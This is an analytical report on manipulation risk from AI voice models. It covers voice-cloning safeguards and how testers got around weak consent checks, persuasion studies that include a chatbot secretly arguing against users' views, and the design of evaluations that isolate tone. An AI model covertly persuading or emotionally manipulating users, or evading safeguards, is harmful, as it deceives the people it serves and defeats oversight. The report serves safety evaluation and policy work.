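This experiment is part of a larger research programme. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarizes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants made simulated investments and others chose between dietary supplements. The AI was least effective on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another. Google DeepMind has published the materials so other researchers can repeat the studies.

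If results do not carry over from investments to supplements, there is little reason to assume they carry over from text to speech. The programme is still a better starting point for a voice test than OpenAI's 2024 study, because it measures actions and covers decisions about money. A researcher could have some participants hear a neutral voice and others an urgent one, then compare how much each group invests.

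King wrote in March 2026 that the team would next study how "audio, video, and image inputs" contribute to manipulation. The wording is ambiguous because an audio input could be the user's speech. In that case, the team would be studying whether a model can exploit cues in a person's voice. That is a real concern about affective voice control, but it is separate from whether the model's own delivery persuades people.

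### Voice models and their text relatives

On the day King's post appeared, Google DeepMind also published *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a new conversational voice model. It gives results for three audio benchmarks. These test whether the model can follow a long spoken conversation, reason about recordings and carry out tasks such as booking travel, but they don't measure its influence on a listener.

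To assess Gemini 3.1 Flash Live for severe risks, including manipulation, Google DeepMind relied on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable model at the time. Pro had not reached any critical level, and Flash Live was less capable, so Google DeepMind was confident that Flash Live was unlikely to reach one either.

This argument works well for weapons and cyberattacks. A model that knows less chemistry does not become more dangerous because it can talk. The argument is less convincing for manipulation, where the voice may be part of the capability. Suppose that 12% of people donate after a written conversation with the stronger model and 10% after one with the weaker model. If speaking adds 5 points to the weaker model's rate, 15% will donate, and it will be the more effective of the two.

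An evaluation of another model cannot show how much delivery adds to the persuasiveness of a Gemini voice. Google DeepMind could reply that the addition is too small to matter, since Van Zant and Berger measured only small effects of delivery. Gemini 3 Pro's results were well short of the alert threshold, so a small addition would probably not have pushed the model past it. But Van Zant and Berger's speakers were untrained, and a Gemini voice might have a larger effect.

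Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (August 2026) uses the same reasoning, relying on assessments of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This raises fewer doubts here because two of the three models only turn speech into text, so they produce no speech, and the third translates what someone else has said. The translation model's delivery can still mislead, however. Google DeepMind warns that the translated voice may change after a long pause, or stay the same when a different person starts speaking. A listener could attribute a sudden change of voice to the person on the other end of the call.

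Google's framework considers modality (whether a model handles text, sound or images), among other characteristics, when judging whether a later version has changed enough to need another full assessment. The company could therefore treat an expressive voice as a reason to repeat the manipulation study under its existing policy.

Google's documentation of manipulation has since grown. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 14 pages to the subject, including a threat model and testing by independent organizations, compared with about three in the report on Gemini 3 Pro. But people talk to a different model. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026 to succeed a voice model less than three months old. Gemini 4 Live builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, according to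 TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a software directory entry that draws on Google's model card.

*Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced that Gemini 4 Live comes with more than 2,000 voices, a number that makes thorough testing much harder. Girard and colleagues found that voices within one system can differ considerably in appeal, so a result for one Gemini voice may not hold for another. Playing each voice to 400 different people would take more than 800,000 participants, even without varying the emotion. A developer would have to test a sample or use quick ratings to pick out the voices most likely to persuade. The second method is cheaper but could pick out the wrong voices, since ratings and choices sometimes pointed in opposite directions in the Mandarin experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

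## How expressive and cloned voices are restricted

Developers limit whose voice a speech model can use, what it can say, how it can sound, and which customers get access. They have fairly detailed rules on identity and content, but few on emotion and manner of speaking.

### Preset voices and the output classifier

OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices created with voice actors. But a model that generates audio directly can switch to another voice, because it has learned from many speakers and receives the user's speech as input. During testing, OpenAI observed rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

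OpenAI took two measures to keep GPT-4o to the selected preset voice. It trained the model on example answers in that voice, and it built a separate classifier that checks the audio while GPT-4o is speaking and blocks it if the speaker does not match the preset.

OpenAI reports that, in tests on English conversations, the classifier caught every real deviation (a recall of 1.0) and about 96% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96). The other 4% or so interrupted the correct voice. In other languages, recall was also 1.0 and precision was 0.95. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may disconnect more of those conversations than necessary.

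Precision depends heavily on how common wrong voices are. Suppose the test had 500 conversations with a wrong voice and 500 with the right one. A classifier with these scores would catch all 500 wrong voices and raise about 21 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of roughly 4%. If only one everyday conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, 100,000 conversations would produce 100 correct alarms and about 4,200 false ones, reducing precision to about 2%. OpenAI does not report the mix of conversations in its test, so the true rate could be better or worse.

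Even if the perfect recall came from a test with 300 deviations, the classifier could still miss close to 1% of deviations in the long run. OpenAI also counts only "meaningful" deviations, which presumably leaves out slight changes in the voice.

The classifier checks who is speaking, so a preset voice that pleaded or sobbed would pass as long as it still sounded like the same actor.

### Voice Engine and custom voices

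OpenAI has gradually made it easier for customers to create new voices. In late 2022 it developed Voice Engine, which can copy a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI used the model to produce the preset voices in its own products but offered cloning only to a small group of partners.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says that partners needed the original speaker's explicit and informed consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. One partner, a medical institute, used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. A complete ban on cloning would prevent uses like this one.

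Before anyone released such technology widely, OpenAI also wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) confirmed that Voice Engine was still not widely available.

As of October 2026, OpenAI offers developers two ways to create a voice. Any API customer can describe a voice in writing and use the result with GPT-Live. The rules forbid children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. Copying a voice from a recording is still limited to eligible customers, who must contact the sales team. The speaker must also record a consent sentence, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages. The system rejects the recording if the wording differs from the script or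 the voice does not match the sample.

This consent check meets the first of OpenAI's two conditions from 2024. Its guide to custom voices does not describe a no-go list.

Someone could try to get around the ban on naming people by describing a real person's accent, age and pitch. A description is much less precise than a recording, so the result would probably resemble a type of person more than an individual. That could still help impostors like the fake lawyers in the alleged $129 million fraud, whose target had never heard the real people.

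ChatGPT limits users to nine predefined voices, and OpenAI says it has safeguards to stop GPT-Live from imitating a real person.

xAI makes cloning available to more customers. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, as it stood in May 2026, a customer can upload one clip of up to two minutes through a web console and create up to 30 voices for free. Creating voices through the programming interface requires an enterprise contract. The service is available only in the United States, excluding Illinois, a state with an unusually strict law on biometric data. The guide mentions no consent recording, although the console may include a check that the guide leaves out.

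### Consent checks at cloning companies

Specialist cloning companies have varied widely in how they check for consent. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* announced an assessment of six popular services. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio, as a scammer might. They succeeded easily with four of the six, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

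| Service | Consent check | Result or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo and PlayHT (2025) | User declares a right to clone the voice | Testers cloned the employee's voice |
| Speechify (2025) | User declares a right to clone the voice | Testers cloned the employee's voice |
| Speechify (2026) | Declaration and a prompt to read a script | Service allegedly does not check the words |
| Resemble AI (2025) | Live recording | Testers got around it with recorded audio |
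| Descript (2025) | Recorded statement of consent | Hard to fake without another cloning service |
| OpenAI (2026) | Recorded statement in the same voice as the sample | Eligible customers only |

Brookman says that both Descript and Resemble AI required a specific phrase. NBC Miami says that Resemble AI required users to record in real time, and considers Descript's safeguard the only one that is somewhat effective. Microsoft's instructions for developers explain how to add a speaker's consent recording to a "personal voice" project.

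Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, provides newer information about Speechify. The students found that Speechify Studio asked them to read a script but accepted a recording with different words or an uploaded audio file. The complaint argues that the script prompt is deceptive because it looks like a safeguard but does not work as one. These are an advocacy group's draft allegations, and the document does not include a reply from Speechify.

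Consent statements can also be less reliable when other services clone voices without strict checks. NBC Miami notes that someone could fake Descript's statement with a clone from another company. But a scammer who already had a good clone would have little reason to do so, because they could use it for the scam call itself. Strict checks at one company may therefore move misuse elsewhere more than they reduce it.

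### Blocked voices and watermarks

Some companies also block particular voices, whatever the user declares. Biometric Update describes a safeguard called No-Go Voice, apparently at ElevenLabs, that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. According to Brookman, the makers of the fake Biden robocall used ElevenLabs in January 2024. The Speechify complaint alleges that its testers could still clone Biden's voice there in 2026 and make it repeat the robocall's message.

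A list of blocked public figures does little to protect other people, because a company needs a recording of a voice to block it, and it has none of most people's relatives or managers. Among the reported impersonations, such a list might have stopped the Biden call and perhaps the imitation of the Italian defence minister, but it probably would not have covered the California kidnapping or the frauds against Arup and the British energy company.

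ElevenLabs' other safeguards apparently include a "voice CAPTCHA", a test meant to confirm that the speaker is present. But Consumer Reports cloned a voice on ElevenLabs after making only a declaration, so the test cannot have covered every way of cloning a voice.

A watermark is a signal hidden in audio that software can detect but people normally cannot hear. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has put SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, into supported audio from GPT-Live, both in ChatGPT and in other companies' products. OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks audio files for the mark. Consumer Reports recommended that every voice-cloning company use watermarks and provide a detector for its own output.

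This helps an investigator who has a recording more than it helps the person answering the phone. A parent who hears a crying child cannot upload the call to a detector before responding, and in Del Mastro's case there was apparently no recording to check. Audio without a watermark may also be synthetic, since it could have come from a system that doesn't add one.

### What a voice may say

Most of the content controls began as controls on text. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's reply, and blocked output in certain severe categories. It treated erotic and violent speech more strictly because hearing such material may be more evocative or harmful than reading it. If a transcript showed that the user had asked for such content, the system blocked the response.

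This rule exists because of how speech is delivered, but it applies to the words themselves. A request for an erotic story would trigger it, while a request for a weather forecast in a seductive whisper might not.

In a voice conversation, the listener starts to hear an answer before it is complete, so checking the finished transcript can be too late. GPT-Live's safeguards check both the user's and the model's speech during the conversation. OpenAI says that if they detect something potentially unsafe, they can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. Monitors can also end conversations about biological and chemical weapons, and repeated abuse can lead to worse service for that user. OpenAI does not say whether these checks use the sound of the conversation as well as the words.

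A gradual response makes sense for voice because an assistant that stops mid-sentence could further upset a distressed user, while a message with a crisis line might help.

Consumer Reports also wants cloning services to add "semantic guardrails", which flag phrases that scammers commonly use. The Speechify testers allege that the service read all their scam scripts without a warning, including ones about an unpaid parcel fee, gift cards for a boss, a tax debt and a grandchild who needed bail. Filters would have caught these obvious examples, but they would also have to distinguish scams from a bank's real fraud warnings and films about fraud. Many sentences in a scam are also harmless on their own, and one like "Grandma, is that you?" becomes dangerous mainly because of who seems to be asking.

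### How a voice may sound

Published rules cover a voice's manner much less than its identity. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes a rule about identity, "Always use the [selected] preset voice", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In its announcement of the same version, OpenAI describes a default style that is warm, empathetic and helpful, and says the guidance on style, including in voice conversations, aims at clarity and usability. Developers can change this default.

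The GPT-Live system card and the custom voice guides from OpenAI and xAI set no limits on emotional intensity, urgency, flirtation or feigned distress. xAI's guide advises customers to "speak expressively" in their sample because the copied voice will be just as expressive.

General rules still cover some of these cases, but they restrict the speaker's purpose rather than the sound of the voice. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in the late 2025 version, prohibit deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation. A call in which a voice sobs to get money from a grandmother would break these rules because it is a scam, while the same sob in an audiobook would be allowed.

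There is a good case for restricting voices by purpose. Actors, novelists and people who train emergency call handlers all need voices that can sound terrified, and no threshold of loudness or pitch separates acting from manipulation. The approach is weaker when the purpose looks innocent. If a companion app says a polite goodbye in a hurt voice and users stay longer, nobody has lost money, and these rules may not apply.

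A more specific rule could depend on whether the assistant is speaking as itself or playing a character. For example, a developer could forbid an assistant from sounding hurt when a user leaves or rejects its advice, but allow the same tone when the user asks it to play a character. OpenAI could enforce such a rule by adding an emotion check to the program that already compares GPT-4o's output with a preset voice. The emotion check would probably make more mistakes than the voice comparison, because people disagree more about emotion than about whether two clips come from the same actor.

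The Speechify complaint describes a service that did not restrict how a voice could sound. The script for the arrested grandchild began by directing the voice to sound muffled, distressed and scared. According to the complaint, the service read scam scripts in a "breathless, panicked voice". Few experiments have studied this combination of a cloned identity and displayed distress. The testers obtained it from a commercial product whose cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month.

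Restrictions can also apply to what a system infers from the user's voice, since adapting to a listener requires judging them to some degree. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions about a speaker's intelligence or personality and to answer questions about accent cautiously. In OpenAI's tests, the share of correct responses to such questions rose from 60% in an early version to 84% at release. OpenAI's list of traits that GPT-4o should not infer omits mood. The training also covered only answers to questions, so it would not necessarily stop a model from softening its voice when a user sounded lonely.

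### Who may use a voice

Developers can also restrict who can use voice features and for what purposes. Parents can decide whether their teenagers may use ChatGPT Voice. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits customers from generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate or party, including in audio. This would cover a robocall urging people to vote for a senator, whatever its voice or tone.

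Such rules are easier to enforce when a company knows its customers. In 2025, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to create a clone. Consumer Reports recommended collecting credit card details as well, so that investigators could trace fraudulent audio to a user. A criminal can use a stolen card, but that adds cost and leaves another trail. Consumer Reports also suggested that companies consider supervising cloning themselves instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product. OpenAI partly does this by sending customers to its sales team.

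### Open-weight models

All of these controls assume that the company runs the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The user can leave out the moderation model and the program that checks the speaker's identity. The developer cannot interrupt the conversation or close the account. A licence may still forbid impersonation, but the developer usually cannot see whether people obey it.

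Restrictions inside the model last longer, although a user may be able to train them away. Roy and colleagues needed only a few hours of training to turn Moshi, an open-weight model with a fixed voice, into PersonaPlex. Users can also skip watermarking if a separate program adds the mark after the model generates the speech. Training the model to produce the mark itself makes it harder, but not impossible, to remove.

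Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, conceded that open-source cloning software complicates matters, as Claburn reported for *The Register*. Controls on commercial services can still help. Brookman argues that scammers mostly use existing commercial tools, often free or very cheap, instead of building their own. Some would lack the skill or patience to set up a model at home. The benefit of stricter checks depends on how many scammers would switch to open-source software and how many would go back to an ordinary voice.

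### American and European law

The law still applies to people who run their own models. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* summarizes this as making AI voices in robocalls illegal, but the act allows such calls with the recipient's prior consent and in some other cases. The act applies equally to calm and panicked synthetic voices, and it does not restrict the voice that answers when a customer phones a bank.

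The FCC's ruling interprets an existing law, and its authority in private lawsuits has weakened. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to accept the FCC's reading of the law. A judge could still agree with the FCC that a cloned voice is "artificial", which is a natural reading of the word.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating how something is said. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability,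 or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Agent Liability EU notes.

Article 5 does not mention tone of voice, but its wording is broad enough to include it. A regulator would not have to separate the effect of the voice from that of the words, because the ban applies to the technique as a whole. Proving significant harm would be harder. Ten extra minutes of conversation after the companion app's hurt goodbye would probably not be enough, but the case would be much stronger if the same voice persuaded a user to hand over their savings.

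Article 50's disclosure requirements took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to AI systems in every risk category, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). People must be told that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious, and providers must mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can detect, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains. Anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial.

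According to Usercentrics, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July gave older systems more time to comply with the marking rule. The law firm Cobalt says systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026. The duty therefore now covers old and new systems, although nobody has to mark audio that was in circulation before August. The European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July and has published a voluntary code of practice on marking.

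Article 50 also requires organizations that use an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. This could apply to a sales agent that detects frustration in a caller's voice and changes its tone in response. The company would have to tell the caller about the detection, but Article 50 would not limit how soothing or urgent the agent could sound.

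## Should dangerous-capability evaluations test delivery?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all published tests of persuasion or manipulation, but none separates the effect of a voice from the effect of its words. OpenAI came closest with GPT-4o, but its 65% and 78% results compare speakers who said different things. A test that isolated delivery would cost money and could delay a release, so developers need some reason to think that delivery changes what people do and that knowing the size of the effect would change their own decisions.

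### What a test of the words misses

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the Google DeepMind studies that King summarized. The researchers used a language model to search chat logs for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Like any method that scores transcripts, this one would miss manipulation through tone of voice.

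Audits after release could have the same weakness. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) suggests that outsiders could catch a chatbot that covertly promotes an opinion, because its replies would reveal the bias. But if a voice assistant sounded slightly warmer whenever a user praised one candidate, an auditor who compared only the text of its replies would miss the bias.

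Results from text may also fail to carry over to speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on requests that become risky only because of how they sound, such as a child asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The leading models usually recognized a child's voice when asked about it directly, and they responded sensibly when a written prompt said the speaker was a child. When they had only the sound, they often answered as if an adult had asked. Their refusals of openly harmful requests carried over to speech much better. The study did not test how users react to a model's voice, but it shows that good behaviour in text does not guarantee good behaviour in speech.

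There is still little direct evidence on spoken persuasion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that an AI persuaded people in both text and audio, but only 24 of its 171 participants used audio. Those 24 also saw a transcript as they talked, so the experiment cannot show what the voice added.

Finally, a familiar voice can win compliance without any argument. A son who phones his mother to say that he is stranded and needs £50 doesn't have to change her opinion about anything, so a question about policy opinions would not measure this effect.

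### Do facts do most of the work?

The best argument against testing delivery comes from large experiments on text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

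*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies. Without those limits, the AI persuaded people more than any group of humans did, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

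If models persuade mainly through facts, tone may matter little, and speaking could even make a model less persuasive than writing. At 150 words per minute, a 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to say. If speaking instead of writing removed ten factual claims from a conversation, the model would lose about 3 points of persuasion, at 0.3 points per claim. Its voice would have to add that much for speech to be as persuasive as text.

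But both studies used only text, so neither could have detected an effect of delivery. The limits on the AI also changed the length and speed of its replies along with the number of claims, so it is hard to attribute the difference in persuasion to the claims alone. In their study of experts, Hackenburg and colleagues list speech as an open question. They also cite research that found only small gains from video over text and no gain from adding high-quality listening to video conversations. These findings make a very large effect of voice less likely, but they do not measure the effect of changing a speaker's tone while keeping the words the same.

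### Opinions and actions

The large text experiments also mainly measured opinions, whereas fraud and most other serious harms depend on what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied both. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, AI models promoted causes such as electoral reform and better treatment of pigs. Participants could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. Typed conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

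The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the later experiment. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. Its effect on signatures was 16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the other strategies.

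The strategy that best explains changes of opinion does not explain actions, which weakens the case for ignoring delivery. It doesn't follow that emotion explains actions. One of the eight strategies used vivid imagery and moral outrage, and it was not among the top three for signatures. All eight fell within a range of 7.5 points.

The correlations are also imprecise. With only 15 and eight data points, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate relationship is still possible. In the study of experts, an AI that gave people facts about what a donation achieves raised giving to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers. Facts may therefore help when they concern the action itself, although the researchers did not test an AI that asked for money without them.

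Researchers testing delivery must measure an action directly, because an expressive voice might leave opinions unchanged and still get more people to sign a petition. In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, but it increased signatures mostly among people who already did. A test that recruited only opponents, as a study of persuasion might, would miss the people most likely to act.

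### Are the effects of tone too small to matter?

Van Zant and Berger's persuasive readings improved attitudes by 0.15 to 0.28 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, these effects would equal about 4 to 7 points. In the political experiments, telling a model to use facts increased persuasion by 2.3 points over the basic prompt. By that standard, tone could matter as much as one of the most effective known changes to wording.

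The comparison is rough because people probably hold weaker views about an unfamiliar television than about immigration or tax. A voice that adds 5 points to a television's rating might add much less to support for a policy. The matched-text experiments with synthetic speech don't settle the question either, since most measured preferences or impressions of the speaker.

Ordinary readings are also a poor guide to what a model could do if someone optimized it. In their text experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a user's opinion most, then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models. Someone could do the same with a voice by generating 12 readings of one sentence and playing the one that a trained model predicts will persuade best. A dangerous-capability evaluation should test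 this method.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A large experimental effect may matter little if persuasive conversations rarely happen. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

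| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

About 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that was easy to bring up and had added prompts about economic news. Lack of exposure cannot explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the covert arguments was still only 0.068. Those arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words naming basic income in each covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

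These results are evidence against using paid conversations in persuasion tests to predict everyday influence. Velez and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure how often persuasive content reaches users as well as how well it works. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of total influence. If 2% of an assistant's million users ask it how to vote, and an expressive voice changes the choice of 3% of them, it changes 600 votes. If only 0.1% ask, it changes 30.

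Voice could alter both parts of that calculation. The chatbot in the trial offered a hands-free voice mode, but the main results combine spoken and typed use, so they do not show whether voice mattered. People in the 28-day ChatGPT trial spent slightly longer with the expressive voice than with the neutral one, which would give it a few more chances to persuade. A phone call avoids much of the exposure problem because the caller chooses the subject and makes the request openly. The person who answers can still hang up, unlike a survey participant who is paid to stay. For a sales or scam call, the larger figure in the trial is probably the better starting point, though likely too high.

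### Is impersonation just fraud?

A developer could accept that cloned voices are dangerous and still object to measuring how well they persuade. Fraud is already illegal, and consent checks, bank controls and caller verification can reduce it without anyone knowing whether a clone fools 30% or 60% of parents.

This objection is largely right about clones of particular people. A test is worth running only if some result would change what the developer does. A company should ask for the speaker's consent whatever success rate the test finds, because there is seldom a good reason to copy someone's voice without it. Simulated scam calls can still show whether a new model makes fraud cheaper or reaches victims whom older tools could not. Banks and police could use that information too.

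The argument doesn't extend to a voice's emotion or manner. Developers have few rules about these, and they can't simply forbid a pleading or frightened voice because it has many legitimate uses. Fraud controls would also miss legal forms of pressure, such as an anxious voice used to sell an overpriced insurance policy without any false claims. Developers don't know in advance how to handle these cases, so a test result could change what they decide. If money is short, a controlled test of tone is likely to be more useful than another test of relatives' cloned voices.

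### A test that could decide

In the central experiment, each participant would receive a message with either strong or weak arguments, as written text, flat speech or expressive speech. If the message asked for a donation to a small charity, the strong version might explain what each pound buys and cite an independent audit, while the weak version might praise the charity's logo and the age of its offices. Each version would use the same words in all three forms.

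The researchers would assign people at random and ask them about the charity before and after the message. Everyone would then receive a £1 bonus and choose how much of it to donate. Because the donations would be real, an expressive voice could not succeed merely by sounding pleasant. Researchers could measure other actions instead. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a text experiment with 2,012 people, measured how many chose a sponsored book from a set of five. When an AI promoted the sponsored books, 61% chose one, compared with 22% when the books only had a favourable position in search results.

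The "flat" version should be an ordinary neutral reading, since a robotic monotone could annoy listeners and make the expressive voice look better than it is. The researchers should use each synthetic voice for both spoken versions, to keep vocal identity the same, and include perhaps ten voices so that the result doesn't depend on an unusual one. They should first search for the most effective expressive settings and then test those on new people, because the reading they select might have done well by chance.

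Crossing delivery with argument strength would help to show how tone persuades. Let E and F stand for expressive and flat speech. The quantity of interest is

[Y(weak, E) − Y(weak, F)] − [Y(strong, E) − Y(strong, F)].

If expressive speech raises support from 50 to 54 when the arguments are weak and from 60 to 61 when they are strong, the gain is 3 points larger for weak arguments. This would suggest that listeners are using the tone as a substitute for good reasons. A larger gain for strong arguments would suggest that an engaging voice makes listeners pay more attention to the arguments, which is much less worrying.

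Comparing text with flat speech estimates the effect of hearing the message rather than reading it, and comparing the two spoken versions estimates the effect of tone. A developer that has already run a large persuasion study in text needs both estimates to judge how far its result applies to a voice product.

A second stage could test live conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' text experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message of about 200 words, so a scripted test may underestimate the danger. But live speech also changes the content. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), people who debated an AI by voice exchanged more messages and more words than those who typed. Researchers who start with fixed words would learn how much of a later difference the sound alone could explain.

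### How many people it would need

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. For a comparison between two groups, the number in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference to be detected. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 2 points, the formula gives about 2,450 people per group.

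Asking the same question before the message can considerably reduce the number of people needed, because much of the variation in answers comes from opinions people already held. If the correlation between the first and last answers is r, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.9 reduces 2,450 people to about 466, but a correlation of 0.7 reduces it only to about 1,250, so it is worth measuring opinion carefully. In their study of experts, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the answers to three questions, which helps because random errors partly cancel out.

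Detecting a 2-point interaction between delivery and argument strength takes twice as many people in each cell (one combination of message and form) as detecting a 2-point difference between two cells. The interaction combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance.

| | No adjustment for first answers | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-point difference, people per group | 2,450 | 466 |
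| 2-point interaction, people per cell | 4,900 | 932 |
| Full experiment with six cells | 29,400 | 5,600 |

An experiment with 5,600 people is large for a university laboratory but ordinary for recent AI persuasion research. It would be smaller than the petition study and less than a tenth the size of the largest text study. Each form of delivery would appear with both strong and weak arguments, so 1,864 people would hear each kind of speech, enough to detect an average effect of tone on opinion as small as 1 point.

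Actions such as donating are harder to measure precisely than opinions, because researchers have no earlier answer from each person to adjust for. If about 30% of people donate, groups of 1,864 could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point difference would require around 8,400 people per group. Researchers who care most about behaviour should choose the sample size for the donation question and treat the opinion results as secondary.

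A later follow-up would need more participants because persuasion fades. In the largest text study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the study of experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If expressive speech added 2 points at first and 40% of that remained after a month, detecting the remaining 0.8 points would take about 2,900 people per group, even with a correlation of 0.9. After ten months, with about 14% remaining, it would take roughly 24,000 per group.

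A follow-up after a month is reasonable for political messages, but it would be informative only if the initial effect were fairly large. For fraud, researchers can learn more by checking whether people act within the first hour.

### Could audio models do the grading?

Paying thousands of listeners to test every new voice would be slow and expensive. Using an audio model to estimate a recording's effect would be much cheaper, but audits published in 2026 suggest that such models do not yet assess tone reliably.

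*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on judging which of two recordings better matched an instruction, such as to whisper or to stress a certain word. Human listeners judged a sample of the same pairs. The models could also call a tie, except on speaking rate, so guessing would give 50% for speaking rate and 33% for everything else.

| Judgement | People | Best overall model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
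|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| Speaking style | 85.7% | 48.5% |
| Emphasis | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Apparent gender | 80.7% | 64.2% |
| Apparent age | 52.7% | 56.5% |
| Average | 79.2% | 61.5% |

Ties caused much of the trouble. When two recordings matched the requested style equally well or badly, Gemini called it a tie only 18% of the time and otherwise picked a winner. If a developer used Gemini to rank hundreds of voices, many of the differences in the ranking would not reflect real differences between the voices. Some models also favoured a recording because it came first, or because it came second.

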